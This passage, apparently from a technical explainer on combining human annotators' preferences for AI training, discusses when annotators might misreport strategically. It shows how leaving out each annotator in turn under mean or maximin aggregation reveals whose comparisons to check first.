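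The amount of this protection a developer needs depends on who the annotators are. Paid crowdworkers who label unrelated prompts have little reason to care about the final policy, so carelessness is probably a bigger problem than strategic misreporting. Representatives of political parties or companies on a panel of ten have a motive to misreport and enough influence to act on it. For such a panel, the calculation in step 3 of the payment scheme is useful even without payments. The developer repeats the merge without each annotator in turn and records how much the others' rewards change. In the running example, removing annotator 3 changes nothing under the plain mean, but under maximin it switches the choice from Z to X and gives each of the other two annotators 2 more units. The developer can use this result to decide whose comparisons to check first, for instance by asking for the reasons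 behind them. It isn't evidence of dishonesty, since annotator 3 may sincerely dislike X.
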